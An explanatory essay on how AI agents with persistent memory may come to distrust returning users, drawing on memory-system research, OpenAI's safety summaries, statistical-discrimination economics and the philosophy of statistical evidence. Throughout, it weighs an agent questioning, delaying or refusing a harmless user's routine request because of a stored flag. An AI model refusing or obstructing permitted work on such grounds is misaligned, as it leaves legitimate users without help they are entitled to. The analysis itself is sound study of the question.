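# When an AI agent's memory of a user justifies distrust in advance

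## How an AI agent comes to distrust a user it remembers

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks for a person, such as writing software or searching files. Early agents kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Many now have persistent memory, which is information about a user that an AI system stores in one session and uses in later ones. Developers added it so that people would not have to repeat themselves. But this memory can include a user's past conduct as well as their projects and tastes, and an agent that remembers a suspicious request from last week may answer a harmless one differently today. The result is preemptive distrust, which means treating a user as a likely wrongdoer before anything in the current session supports it.

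Suppose a security engineer at a company with a few hundred servers asks a coding agent whether an attacker could trigger a flaw in the servers' file-transfer library from outside the company's network. She also asks for a short program that does so. Her manager won't approve an emergency update without a demonstration, but she doesn't tell the agent this. The agent declines to write the program, and an automated monitor stores a flag marking her conduct as apparently dangerous. A week later, in a new session, she asks for a script that lists which version of the library each server runs. An agent with no record of her would write this routine script, but an agent with the record might first ask what it is for, or refuse. Neither reaction is absurd, since someone who has just studied a flaw may be looking for servers to attack or, as in this case, to repair.

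### From a conversation to a stored note

A language model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. *Personalize-then-Store* (Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats memory as a separate system, attached to the model, that selects what is worth storing. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this external memory and contrasts it with internal memory, which builds facts about the user into the model itself. External memory entries are mostly ordinary text, so a person with access can read, correct or delete them.

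The usual design has three steps, which *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) labels storage, retrieval and reasoning. In the storage step, the system cuts past dialogue into pieces (single turns, whole sessions or topics) and passes each piece to a language model with a fixed instruction to extract the key facts. The model might reduce the engineer's Monday session to an entry like "User is researching a remotely exploitable flaw in a file-transfer library and asked for a working exploit." This entry is accurate, but it leaves out her question about her own company's network, which was the best clue to what she was doing.

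When the user types a new request, the system measures how similar it is to each stored entry and retrieves the closest few. It often does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The system then gives the model the request together with the retrieved entries. In the paper's notation, a = φ(E\*(q), q), where a is the answer, φ is the model, q is the request, and E\*(q) is the set of entries retrieved for q. Two people who type the same request can therefore get different answers because their entries differ. The formula includes no check on whether an entry is true or gives a fair picture of the person.

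Similarity search retrieves memories by subject. The engineer's script request names the same library as the flagged conversation, so the entry about the exploit will rank near the top. If she had asked for a birthday poem, the search probably would not have retrieved that entry. Distrust that arises this way most affects people whose ordinary work resembles what got them flagged, and a security engineer's work nearly always does.

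Some designs cast a wider net. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025), in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory*, built an agent with four stores:

- the most recent dialogue, word for word;
- summaries of a longer stretch of conversation;
- long-term memories, which the agent finds by similarity search;
- a user profile.

Each long-term memory has a timestamp, descriptive tags and a list of the five most closely related memories, which the system fetches with it. An entry about an exploit can therefore reach the model because it is listed as related to an entry about servers. The profile starts as a form with empty categories for name, age, interests, personality traits and tone, and a language model fills them in as the user talks. The component that writes the final reply uses this profile to tailor the answer to the user. If the profile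 contained a line such as "interested in breaking into systems", that line could also affect the reply to the birthday poem request.

A profile can also record habits. Yeonjun In and colleagues distinguish personal attributes, such as traits and preferences, from behavioral attributes, meaning how a person tends to use an agent. They are interested in behavioral attributes because these help a memory system decide what to keep. The same kind of information can serve as a behavioral fingerprint, a stored pattern of a user's conduct (requests, timing, style, past flags) that a system uses to recognize the user or predict their actions.

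The large commercial assistants work similarly. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, the company added a background process a year later that condenses many conversations into a picture of the user, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory around that process. The sources now include past chats, saved notes, stored files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT looks for stored context when it is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all these sources for every reply.

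Anthropic's assistant Claude saves individual topics during a conversation. It can also search old chats on request, and the search appears on the user's screen. Anthropic says in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* that users can open, edit or delete each saved topic, and that Claude never saves certain facts, including criminal history, even if the user asks. That rule keeps one obvious source of prejudice out of Claude's memory. It is much less clear that the rule would keep out the engineer's exploit entry, because the entry describes a work project and Anthropic lists projects among the things Claude is meant to remember.

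### Who writes the entries, and how well

Users can shape an assistant's memory of them by telling it what to remember, but few do. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had at least one memory entry, and together they had 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations. To see who had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". They found an explicit request behind 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted.

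A keyword search misses requests that people phrase in other ways, so the users' share could be somewhat larger. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same pattern in a bigger sample, attributing 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates to the system. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, an audit of 12,112 memories from 766 people, Garimella observes that the system wrote the memory, even though the user typed the conversation. So the engineer probably did not write the note that counts against her, and she may not know it exists.

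Dash and colleagues also examined what the entries contained, using the language model GPT-4o for most of the labeling. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data in the GDPR sense (roughly, information that relates to an identifiable person), and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These figures are rough, because its labels matched the human annotators' only 74% of the time on this task. Psychological content turned up in 52% of entries, and there the labels matched 93% of the time. Most of that content concerned desires, such as a wish to change one's life. Intentions appeared in 16% of the psychological entries, or about one in twelve entries overall. Intentions are what matter in the engineer's case, because the whole dispute is over what she meant to do.

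On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history. This comparison is generous because the history included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, and the researchers suspect that old memories influence new ones. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. In a stricter test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the full history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries got low ratings only because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred slightly too much. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it stored "User likes Nirvana."

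Such an inference does no harm when it is about music. The same step from a request to an attitude would turn "asked how an exploit works" into "wants to exploit systems". Dash and colleagues sorted entries by legal category and mental state, not by how suspicious they would make a reader, so their data don't measure how often this happens. They also studied ChatGPT's saved notes, an older form of memory than the condensed picture that OpenAI introduced in 2026. The study does show that a system that writes nearly all of its memory entries itself, and gets most of them right, still makes inferences about what people want.

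### Records kept for safety

The kinds of memory described so far exist for personalization. Companies also keep records to catch misuse, and the user's memory settings do not control these. OpenAI tells users that even with memory switched off, ChatGPT may draw on context for safety and security in the few cases where the danger is high. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such record, the safety summary, a short note about earlier signs of danger that for now covers only self-harm and harm to others. Another is the safety identifier, a stable label that OpenAI, in *Safety best practices*, asks businesses building on its models to send with their users' requests so that investigators can trace abuse to one end user.

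These records differ from ordinary memory in their purpose and, independently, in where they take effect. Sometimes the agent reads the record, such as a safety summary or the exploit entry, and then replies more guardedly or asks a question it would otherwise have skipped. In other cases, a separate system acts on the account and the model never sees the record. In mid-2026, for example, a run of flagged cybersecurity requests could lead OpenAI to put extra automated checks on every request from the account for a time, whatever the new request was about.

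The engineer might not be able to tell whether the agent is reading a misleading note about her or her account is restricted, because either way her script arrives late or not at all. If the note is the problem, someone has to correct it, and in ChatGPT or Claude she could often do that herself. But editing the agent's memory won't lift a restriction on her account.

### Caution about a request and distrust of a person

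An agent can turn down a request without distrusting anyone. The philosopher Katherine Hawley (1971–2021) distinguished distrusting people from merely not relying on them, which people constantly do without implying any criticism. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, from the University of St Andrews, gives the example of friends whom nobody relies on to buy champagne five days a week. It would be strange to say that anyone distrusts them, because they never committed to buying any.

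According to Hawley, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and yet not to rely on them to keep it. The commitment may be implicit or come with a role. Without one, neither trust nor distrust makes sense. She imagines two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. Each may predict that the other will shoot, but neither *distrusts* the other, because neither has a commitment to spare the other's life. The engineer, by contrast, uses the agent under a provider's usage policies, so she has a commitment that someone could doubt she will keep.

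Hawley's definition of distrust is too broad. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) describes a shopper, Hilary, who knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas but buys from a local shop because she likes to support local business. Hilary recognizes the retailer's commitment and does not rely on it, so Hawley's definition wrongly counts her as distrusting the retailer. Tallant adds that declining to rely on someone is distrust only if the reason is doubt about whether they can be relied on.

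Whether a language model believes anything or has reservations is disputed, but Tallant's condition can be stated in terms of causes. An agent treats a user with distrust when it withholds something because of what its records indicate about that user. One way to test for this is to ask whether the agent would treat a stranger the same way. On Monday the agent refused to write an exploit for the engineer. If it would have refused anyone who sent the same words, it was being cautious about the request, and she has no more reason to feel accused than a customer whom a pharmacist asks for a prescription. The following week she asks for a script that lists versions. If the agent would write it for a stranger but hesitates for her, it hesitates because of what its records indicate about her.

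Some cases fall between the two. Suppose she had written, "Finish the exploit we discussed last week." The agent would need the record to understand what she wanted, and any caution would still concern the request. An agent can legitimately use a record this way without judging the user. In the version-list case, the request is clear without the record, so the record can only bear on her motives.

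Distrust also comes in degrees. Mild distrust causes friction, a restriction that still lets the user go on, such as a question, a delay or an identity check. Severe distrust causes refusals, and researchers call refusing a harmless request over-refusal. The engineer is a false positive, a harmless user whom the system has flagged. The base rate, the share of all users who are dangerous, limits how many people can end up in her position. If 10 users in 10,000 are dangerous, the base rate is 0.1%, and flagging any of the other 9,990 would be a mistake.

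### What the suspicion rests on

A flag can stand for very different histories. Suppose investigators had established that the engineer once used the agent to break into a competitor's server. Suspicion would then rest on proven misconduct, with no need to guess what she had done or why. It would still be unclear whether an old offense is much reason to distrust a new request for a version list.

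Nobody has established any such thing about her. Her request for an exploit on Monday is ambiguous past conduct, because both attackers and defenders ask for exploits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a program to give vetted security professionals wider access, points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" can be the start of a responsible repair or of an attack. It adds that restrictions have therefore created friction for good-faith work. Similarly, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice that a request is undergoing an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

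An agent might suspect a colleague of the engineer even though he never asked about an exploit. He works at night and sends short, technical requests in quick succession, and several accounts with a similar pattern of behavior have turned out to belong to intruders. The only evidence against him is his resemblance to other users who did harm. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person by the average of their group because better information about them is missing or hard to get.

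These grounds are harder to separate in a working system than on paper. The monitor that flagged the engineer may have learned to recognize danger from other people's conversations. If so, it flagged something she did, but partly because her conversation resembled theirs. Summaries make the grounds even harder to separate, because an entry such as "User has shown interest in attacking systems" could have come from a confirmed break-in, one unclear question or a guess about a pattern. Unless the memory system stores the origin with the entry, the model that later reads it cannot determine which.

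There are four main positions on whether the agent may treat the engineer differently from a stranger. Some would act on the record, because they hold that past conduct is evidence like any other and that an agent that ignores it exposes other people to preventable harm. Others demand individualized evidence, which is evidence of what this person did rather than how often people like her do it. They hold that no statistic about similar users can justify restricting her. Some philosophers defend moral encroachment, the thesis that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. They hold that the risk of wronging her raises the amount of evidence the agent needs before it treats her as dangerous. Others would let the record expire. They hold that even a sound suspicion should lose its force with time, so that a user who has done nothing further can start again.

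## The case for acting on a user's record before new evidence arrives

People who would let the agent act on the record argue that others can get hurt when it doesn't. If the agent must treat the engineer as a stranger, it must do the same for a returning attacker. They can point to a school shooting in Canada. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother and then five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

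Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy, but it saw no credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. Its system for recognizing banned users who came back missed a second account, which OpenAI found only after the user's name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the first account under its newer criteria, which can apply even when a user never mentions a target, a means or a time.

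The premier of British Columbia said that OpenAI had had a chance to alert the authorities and perhaps prevent the attack, CTV News reported in *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says BC premier*. Whether to call the police is a different decision from how an agent should treat a returning user, and her second account is relevant to the latter. If she used that account after the ban, as O'Leary's letter implies, ChatGPT was answering someone OpenAI had already banned, without a record of why.

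The letter doesn't describe what she asked on that account, so we can't tell from it whether a warier agent would have made a difference. It also doesn't give the number of people OpenAI banned over violent content who never hurt anyone. The case shows that losing a signal can matter, but without that number it can't show how useful a typical signal is.

### How much a record should change the estimate

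The economics of statistical discrimination offers a way to work out what a signal is worth. Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) starts with a traveler in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel without looking into either option. Although the hotel would sometimes have been better, the rule is rational if reviews are costly to get and the hotel is worse at least half the time. Phelps argued that an employer who knows little about job applicants might similarly use race or sex as a stand-in for information that would cost too much to collect.

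Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put the model in a simple form:

q̂ = (1 − γ)α + γy

Here q is a worker's true skill, y is a test score that measures it with some error, and α is the average skill of the worker's group. The employer's best estimate, q̂, is a weighted average of the group mean and the score. The weight γ is the reliability of the test:

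γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

Var(q) is the variance of skill within the group, and Var(u) is the variance of the test's error. If the test is perfect, γ is 1 and the employer can ignore the group average. The employer gives that average more weight as the test gets noisier.

For an agent, let q be how dangerous a user is on a scale from 0 to 100, and let y be how dangerous the current request looks. Suppose, for illustration, that q averages 2 for all users and 20 for users with a stored exploit request. The engineer's request for a version list looks like a 10, and γ is 0.25 because a short request is weak evidence of motive. The agent then estimates q as 4 for a stranger (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10) and 17.5 for the engineer (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10).

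Now suppose she attaches her manager's written instructions. The request looks like a 1, and γ rises to 0.9 because the agent has much better evidence of what she is doing. The estimates fall to 1.1 for a stranger and 2.9 for her. The record matters most when the agent can learn little from the request, and good evidence about the present nearly cancels the record's effect.

Phelps's employer relied on traits that applicants had not chosen, whereas the engineer chose to request an exploit. This difference matters ethically, and the statistics also change because an agent with a history has several measurements of the same person. If their errors are independent, the reliability of the average of n measurements is nVar(q) / (nVar(q) + Var(u)). When one measurement has a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75, so the weight on the group average falls from three-quarters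 to one quarter.

A longer history can therefore protect a user. Suppose the engineer's exploit request scored 60 and eight ordinary work sessions scored 2 each. If the agent starts from the average for all users, which is 2, and considers only the exploit request, it estimates 16.5 (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 60). If it considers all nine sessions, which average about 8.4, the estimate falls to 6.8 (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8.4). A system that stores flags but not ordinary work loses the evidence in her favor.

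Employers do seem to learn in this way. In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) used a long-running survey of young American men and their siblings that recorded wages, education and aptitude test scores. If employers first judge workers by easily visible traits such as education, then as they learn how productive each worker is, those traits should affect wages less and traits that are harder to see should affect wages more. The data supported both predictions for education, but the study found little evidence that employers used race in the same way to set wages.

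The arithmetic assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. If the same harmless habit sets off the monitor every time, nine flags carry little more information than one. Judging someone by their personal history also still relies partly on group data. Aigner and Cain asked whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or just places the person in the group with that score. The same question applies to a flag, because the agent needs to know what other people who made exploit requests went on to do before it can tell what such a request predicts about the engineer.

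Even when its estimates are correct, an agent will treat equally harmless users differently if their records differ. If two users both have a true danger of zero, the agent's estimates in the first example, with γ at 0.25, would average 1.5 for the user without a record (0.75 × 2) and 15 for the user with a flag (0.75 × 20). Aigner and Cain derived the same result for equally able workers from groups with different averages. They didn't call it economic discrimination, since each group's pay still matched its productivity, but Phelps wrote that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

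The model also assumes that the averages are accurate. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption for labor markets by arguing that employers who misjudge workers lose money to competitors who don't, but they doubted that such models explain most discrimination in practice. Competition is a weaker check on an AI provider, because a harmless user whom the agent turns away may leave, and the provider never learns of its mistake. A model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury also shows that even an accurate average can result from earlier distrust.

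### From an estimate to a restriction

A probability of danger doesn't by itself determine what the agent should do. That also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, C the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless user, and H the harm prevented by restricting a dangerous one. Restricting the user has an expected benefit of pH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The agent should restrict when

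pH ≥ (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p ≥ C / (C + H).

The more harm a restriction could prevent, the less suspicion an agent needs to justify it, though a more burdensome restriction requires more suspicion.

Suppose an agent has a million users, of whom 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A monitor that flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of harmless ones would flag 900 of the 1,000 dangerous users and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The monitor is good by most standards, yet only 8.3% of the 10,890 users it flags would be dangerous, because harmless users so greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

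Whether 8.3% is enough depends on the restriction. Suppose asking about purpose causes a harmless user 1 unit of trouble and deters enough attackers to avert 50 units of harm per dangerous user asked. H is then 50 times C, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A refusal averts more harm, say 100 units, but a harmless user loses 20 units of work. H is then only 5 times C, so the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The 8.3% figure for flagged users is therefore high enough to justify a question but only about half of what a refusal requires.

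| Policy | Harm averted | Cost to harmless users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question flagged users | 900 × 50 = 45,000 | 9,990 × 1 = 9,990 | +35,010 |
| Question everyone | 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 | 999,000 × 1 = 999,000 | −949,000 |
| Refuse flagged users | 900 × 100 = 90,000 | 9,990 × 20 = 199,800 | −109,800 |

The second row of the table gives the best reason for keeping a record. An agent without one can question everybody, which is enormously burdensome, or nobody, which lets every attacker through. For about 1% of users, the record raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 8.3%, so the agent can limit its caution to them.

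The record hardly matters when H is at least 1,000 times C, as with requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon. The threshold is then no higher than the base rate of 0.1%, so refusing makes sense even for a complete stranger. The record matters most in the middle range, for requests that most people make for ordinary reasons and a few make for bad ones.

The agent should also take the user's answer to its question into account. If a flagged harmless user is six times as likely as a flagged dangerous one to give a convincing explanation, such an explanation lowers the probability of danger from 8.3% to about 1.5%, which is below the threshold for further questions. So the rule supports asking the engineer once and then writing her script, without asking again every week unless something new turns up.

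The weak point is H, which counts only harm that the restriction prevents. A version-list script is easy to find elsewhere, so refusing to write it may not stop any attack. The agent would then hinder the engineer for no benefit, no matter how likely she was to be dangerous.

### What OpenAI has reported about its safety summaries

ChatGPT's safety summaries put this reasoning into practice. They are notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI introduced them in May 2026 for cases where one conversation contains a subtle sign of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless by itself. ChatGPT can respond to the notes by calming the situation, withholding details or steering the user toward something safer.

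OpenAI intends the notes to be factual and narrow in scope. They last for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a summary, how much earlier context it should include and how long the model should consider that context.

The company tested the updates on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. Across separate conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, they improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries themselves averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations.

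These results support the claim that earlier context helps a model respond to danger it would otherwise miss. The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because OpenAI gives no starting figure and doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If the model had responded safely in 40% of the test cases before the update, a relative gain of 52% would bring it to about 61%, while a gain of 52 percentage points would bring it to 92%. The gap between the two quality scores also matters, because a note can be about the right subject and still get a fact wrong.

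OpenAI also didn't publish a false-positive rate, which the decision rule requires. The company did check everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but few people in everyday chats have an alarming history. The people at risk of unfair treatment are harmless users the system has written a summary about, such as a crime novelist or someone who once made a dark joke. Neither the high-risk tests nor the check of everyday chats measured how ChatGPT treats them.

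For now the summaries wouldn't affect the engineer. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where people do far more legitimate work that resembles an attack. If the monitor flagged 3% of harmless users instead of 1%, the share of flagged users who were dangerous would drop from 8.3% to 2.9%, which would barely justify even asking a user a question.

### Why some philosophers defend profiling

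The decision rule adds up harms and benefits across users. The 9,990 harmless people whom the monitor flagged have no say in whether they should bear the burden. Defenders of profiling have tried to explain why this can still be fair.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalizations that are statistically sound but have exceptions, such as those behind laws against owning pit bulls. *Profiling, Good and Bad*, a Harvard Magazine article on Schauer's book, cites a Humane Society finding that pit bulls caused 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites in the United States between 1983 and 1987, although they made up only 1% of dogs. Very few pit bulls ever kill anyone, so a law that singles them out is unfair to most of their owners, but it isn't irrational, because the difference in risk is so large.

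In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer rejects the idea that judging by a general pattern is always or even usually immoral. He accepts that some stereotypes are spurious, that others are self-fulfilling, and that even a sound generalization may sometimes have to give way to justice. On this view, the agent can't dismiss the engineer's record just because most people with such a record are innocent, but its provider has to show that the pattern is real and that acting on it is fair.

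The economist Robert Sugden objects in *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it* that Schauer endorses statistical evidence in civil trials but does not extend the argument to criminal trials, where it seems to apply equally well. Requiring a much higher probability in criminal trials, because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm, would not resolve the problem. A strong enough statistic could reach any threshold below certainty, and many people would still refuse to convict someone on statistics alone. Similarly, a provider that uses records to justify asking a user a question needs to explain why a more accurate monitor wouldn't also justify permanently banning someone who has done nothing wrong.

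In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Risse and Zeckhauser defend a practice that is harder to justify than acting on a user's record. They define racial profiling as any police action that relies on race, ethnicity or national origin and not merely on what a person did. Their defense rests on two empirical assumptions: that membership in some groups correlates with certain crimes, and that stopping members of those groups more often reduces crime more than other measures that cost as much and disrupt as many lives. If either assumption fails, they say, the question of justification doesn't arise.

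The law professor Randall Kennedy argued that the benefits of profiling no longer outweigh its harms once we count the resentment, hurt and loss of trust it causes. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of this harm comes from racism in the wider society, which profiling brings to the surface. If the United States had no profiling but all its other racial injustice remained, they expect that Black Americans would be only slightly better off. They would therefore weigh only that slight difference, the harm that profiling itself adds, against the reduction in crime.

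Risse and Zeckhauser attach two conditions to their defense of profiling. Profiling must help the police enough to justify the extra harm to the people they stop. The unequal burden must also be fair, either because the group that bears it gains more in safety than it loses or because people stopped without cause receive compensation. The defense doesn't cover police abuse or searches beyond what is useful. It also rules out searching only the group most likely to offend, since that would give everyone else what they call a "free crime."

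Risse and Zeckhauser's way of counting harm is open to a serious objection. In a note, they suggest that removing one form of discrimination may help people little while others remain. But if ten practices together do great harm, and ending any one would help only slightly, judging each one separately would allow all ten to continue. They answer that ending racial injustice requires deeper measures than stopping profiling. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the combined burden on one person is small. They also concede that they lack conclusive evidence about how much harm profiling adds.

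Such burdens did accumulate for Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist who drove a gold BMW to work. New Jersey state troopers stopped him more than 50 times between 1991 and 2000, and he said he had never received a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser, who discuss his case, accept that he has a complaint even if other members of his community benefit, because the stops may not benefit him at all. They would allow such a burden only where the need to fight crime is especially urgent. As a milder alternative, they suggest an electronic card on his car to show that the police had already checked him.

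An agent with memory could easily do the equivalent. If the engineer explains once that she maintains her company's servers, the system can store that explanation next to the flag. Otherwise she may face a question every time she mentions a vulnerability, and a burden that looked trivial in the million-user example could become a large one for her. Using her record is easier to defend than racial profiling, because the record concerns her own conduct. Her colleague who works at night is closer to Risse and Zeckhauser's case, since the agent suspects him only because he resembles other people.

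### Records as a deterrent

A user's record can help predict misconduct, and acting on it can also deter misconduct. If misconduct leads to worse treatment later, people who value their access have a reason to behave. They would have that reason even if past conduct predicted nothing about a person's character.

Deterrence works only on people who know that a record exists and have something to lose. A ban meets the first condition. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that most of the company's enforcement makes clear to users that they have crossed a line, and that users can appeal. A memory entry that the system writes without telling the user cannot deter them. The threat of losing an account would not stop someone who is ready to die in an attack.

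Deterrence also fails if people can shed a bad record by starting over under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem for early internet communities such as auction sites and support groups. In its model, members meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. In each round, some members leave and as many newcomers arrive.

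If names are permanent, members can cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. The threat of being cheated in return is enough to sustain almost complete cooperation. It no longer works if members can change names freely, because a member can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer.

The community can deter cheating by making newcomers "pay their dues." Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to accept this until they have built a good record. A new name is then worth less than an old one with a good record, so members no longer gain by cheating and starting again. Honest newcomers are cheated too. When a fraction α of members leaves in each round, the dues reduce the community's average gain by about α / (2 − α), or around 5% if a tenth of the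 members leave.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when people can freely take new names, the community is large, and members occasionally make mistakes, no stable pattern of behavior does appreciably better than one that includes some distrust of newcomers. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to be wary of flagged users and welcoming to everyone else. If opening an account is free, the agent can deter misuse only by treating new accounts somewhat worse than accounts with a long, clean history.

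Free accounts also make flags less accurate. Suppose that 80% of the flagged dangerous users in the million-user example open new accounts, while the harmless ones, including the engineer, keep their old accounts because they have no reason to hide. That leaves 180 dangerous users and 9,990 harmless ones with flags. Only 1.8% of the users still flagged are then dangerous, which is below the 2% threshold for even asking a question.

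A provider can respond by making new identities harder to get. OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, although it failed to do this in the Tumbler Ridge case. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee, but found that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poorer honest people. They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", in which a trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for each community. Encryption can reduce the amount of information the intermediary must be trusted with. The engineer could then use the agent without giving its provider her name, and an attacker with such a pseudonym could not replace it with a clean one.

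## The claim that each user must be judged on individual evidence

Many people would object to the million-user example even if its arithmetic is correct. An agent that questions the engineer because 8.3% of flagged users are dangerous is holding other people's conduct against her, which is why some people demand individualized evidence. This demand needs a defense because it seems to require decision-makers to ignore good information. Philosophers have mostly tested it on court cases, where the probabilities are far higher than 8.3%.

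### When a high probability is not enough

A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. Prosecutors charge John with getting in without paying. Their only evidence is that he was there, which makes the probability of his guilt 99%. Most people would refuse to convict him on that basis, though they would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were wrong 1% of the time. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss this gatecrasher case and a puzzle about a bus in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*.

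In the bus puzzle, a bus causes an accident, and an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A court can hold the company liable based on her testimony. In a second version, nobody saw whose bus it was, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. The risk of error is 30% in both versions, but courts will typically not hold the company liable in the second, and many would not even let a jury hear the evidence.

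The difference can't lie in the probability, so anyone who thinks the courts are right has to explain what else the witness's testimony provides. That explanation should also show whether the engineer's flag is more like the testimony or the market share.

### Evidence with a causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) argued that statistical evidence falls short because it lacks a causal connection to the fact at issue. In her example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night. Mrs. Smith could tell it was a cab but not what color, and Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town that night. If a witness said that the cab looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. The size of Red Cab's fleet has no such connection with the accident. Evidence can also concern the accident's causes. If Red Cab had given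 its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the crash.

To show why causation should matter when the probability is the same, Thomson compares juries with people who claim to know things. Alfred tells Bert, who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, that he knows Bert will lose. Alfred is probably right, but he doesn't know it, and if Bert threw away his tickets on Alfred's word, he could complain even if they lost. A jury that relies on fleet sizes is like Alfred, because its verdict would be true only by luck. Since other people will punish the defendant on the jury's word, Thomson thinks the jury needs evidence that, if genuine, would guarantee that its verdict is true. The worse a mistaken verdict against the defendant would be compared with a mistaken acquittal, the surer the jury must be that it has such evidence.

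By this test, the engineer's flag rests only partly on individualized evidence. Mrs. Smith's glimpse was individualized evidence that a cab had caused the accident, but not that a *red* cab had. Similarly, the exploit request is individualized evidence that the engineer was working on the flaw, because her work explains the request. But attackers and defenders both work on flaws, so to conclude that she is an attacker, the agent has to rely on the share of such people who are attackers, just as the case against Red Cab relies on the size of its fleet. If she had asked how to hide the exploit from her own company's monitoring, the record would be much stronger evidence that she is an attacker, because an intention to attack would explain that request far better than a repair would.

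A colleague who works at night merely resembles known intruders, but Thomson doesn't reject all statistical evidence. She allows that a racial imbalance in a company's workforce can be individualized evidence that it rejected an applicant because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the imbalance and the rejection. The colleague's hours could count in the same way if, for instance, intruders tended to work from a distant time zone. An unexplained correlation would not count, however accurate it was.

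### Evidence that would change with the facts

Enoch and colleagues offer a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus, and the court would not have found against the company. But Blue Bus's market share would have been 70% whichever company's bus caused the accident. Likewise, if John had been one of the ten people with a ticket, the evidence against him would have been the same.

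The agent's suspicion of the engineer fails this test because the flag is there even though she isn't planning an attack. But the agent can gather sensitive evidence by asking what the script is for, provided that attackers and defenders tend to answer differently. Its next decision would then depend partly on what she is doing.

Enoch and colleagues don't think sensitivity is a good enough reason for courts to accept more mistakes. They ask readers to choose which legal system their children would live under, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

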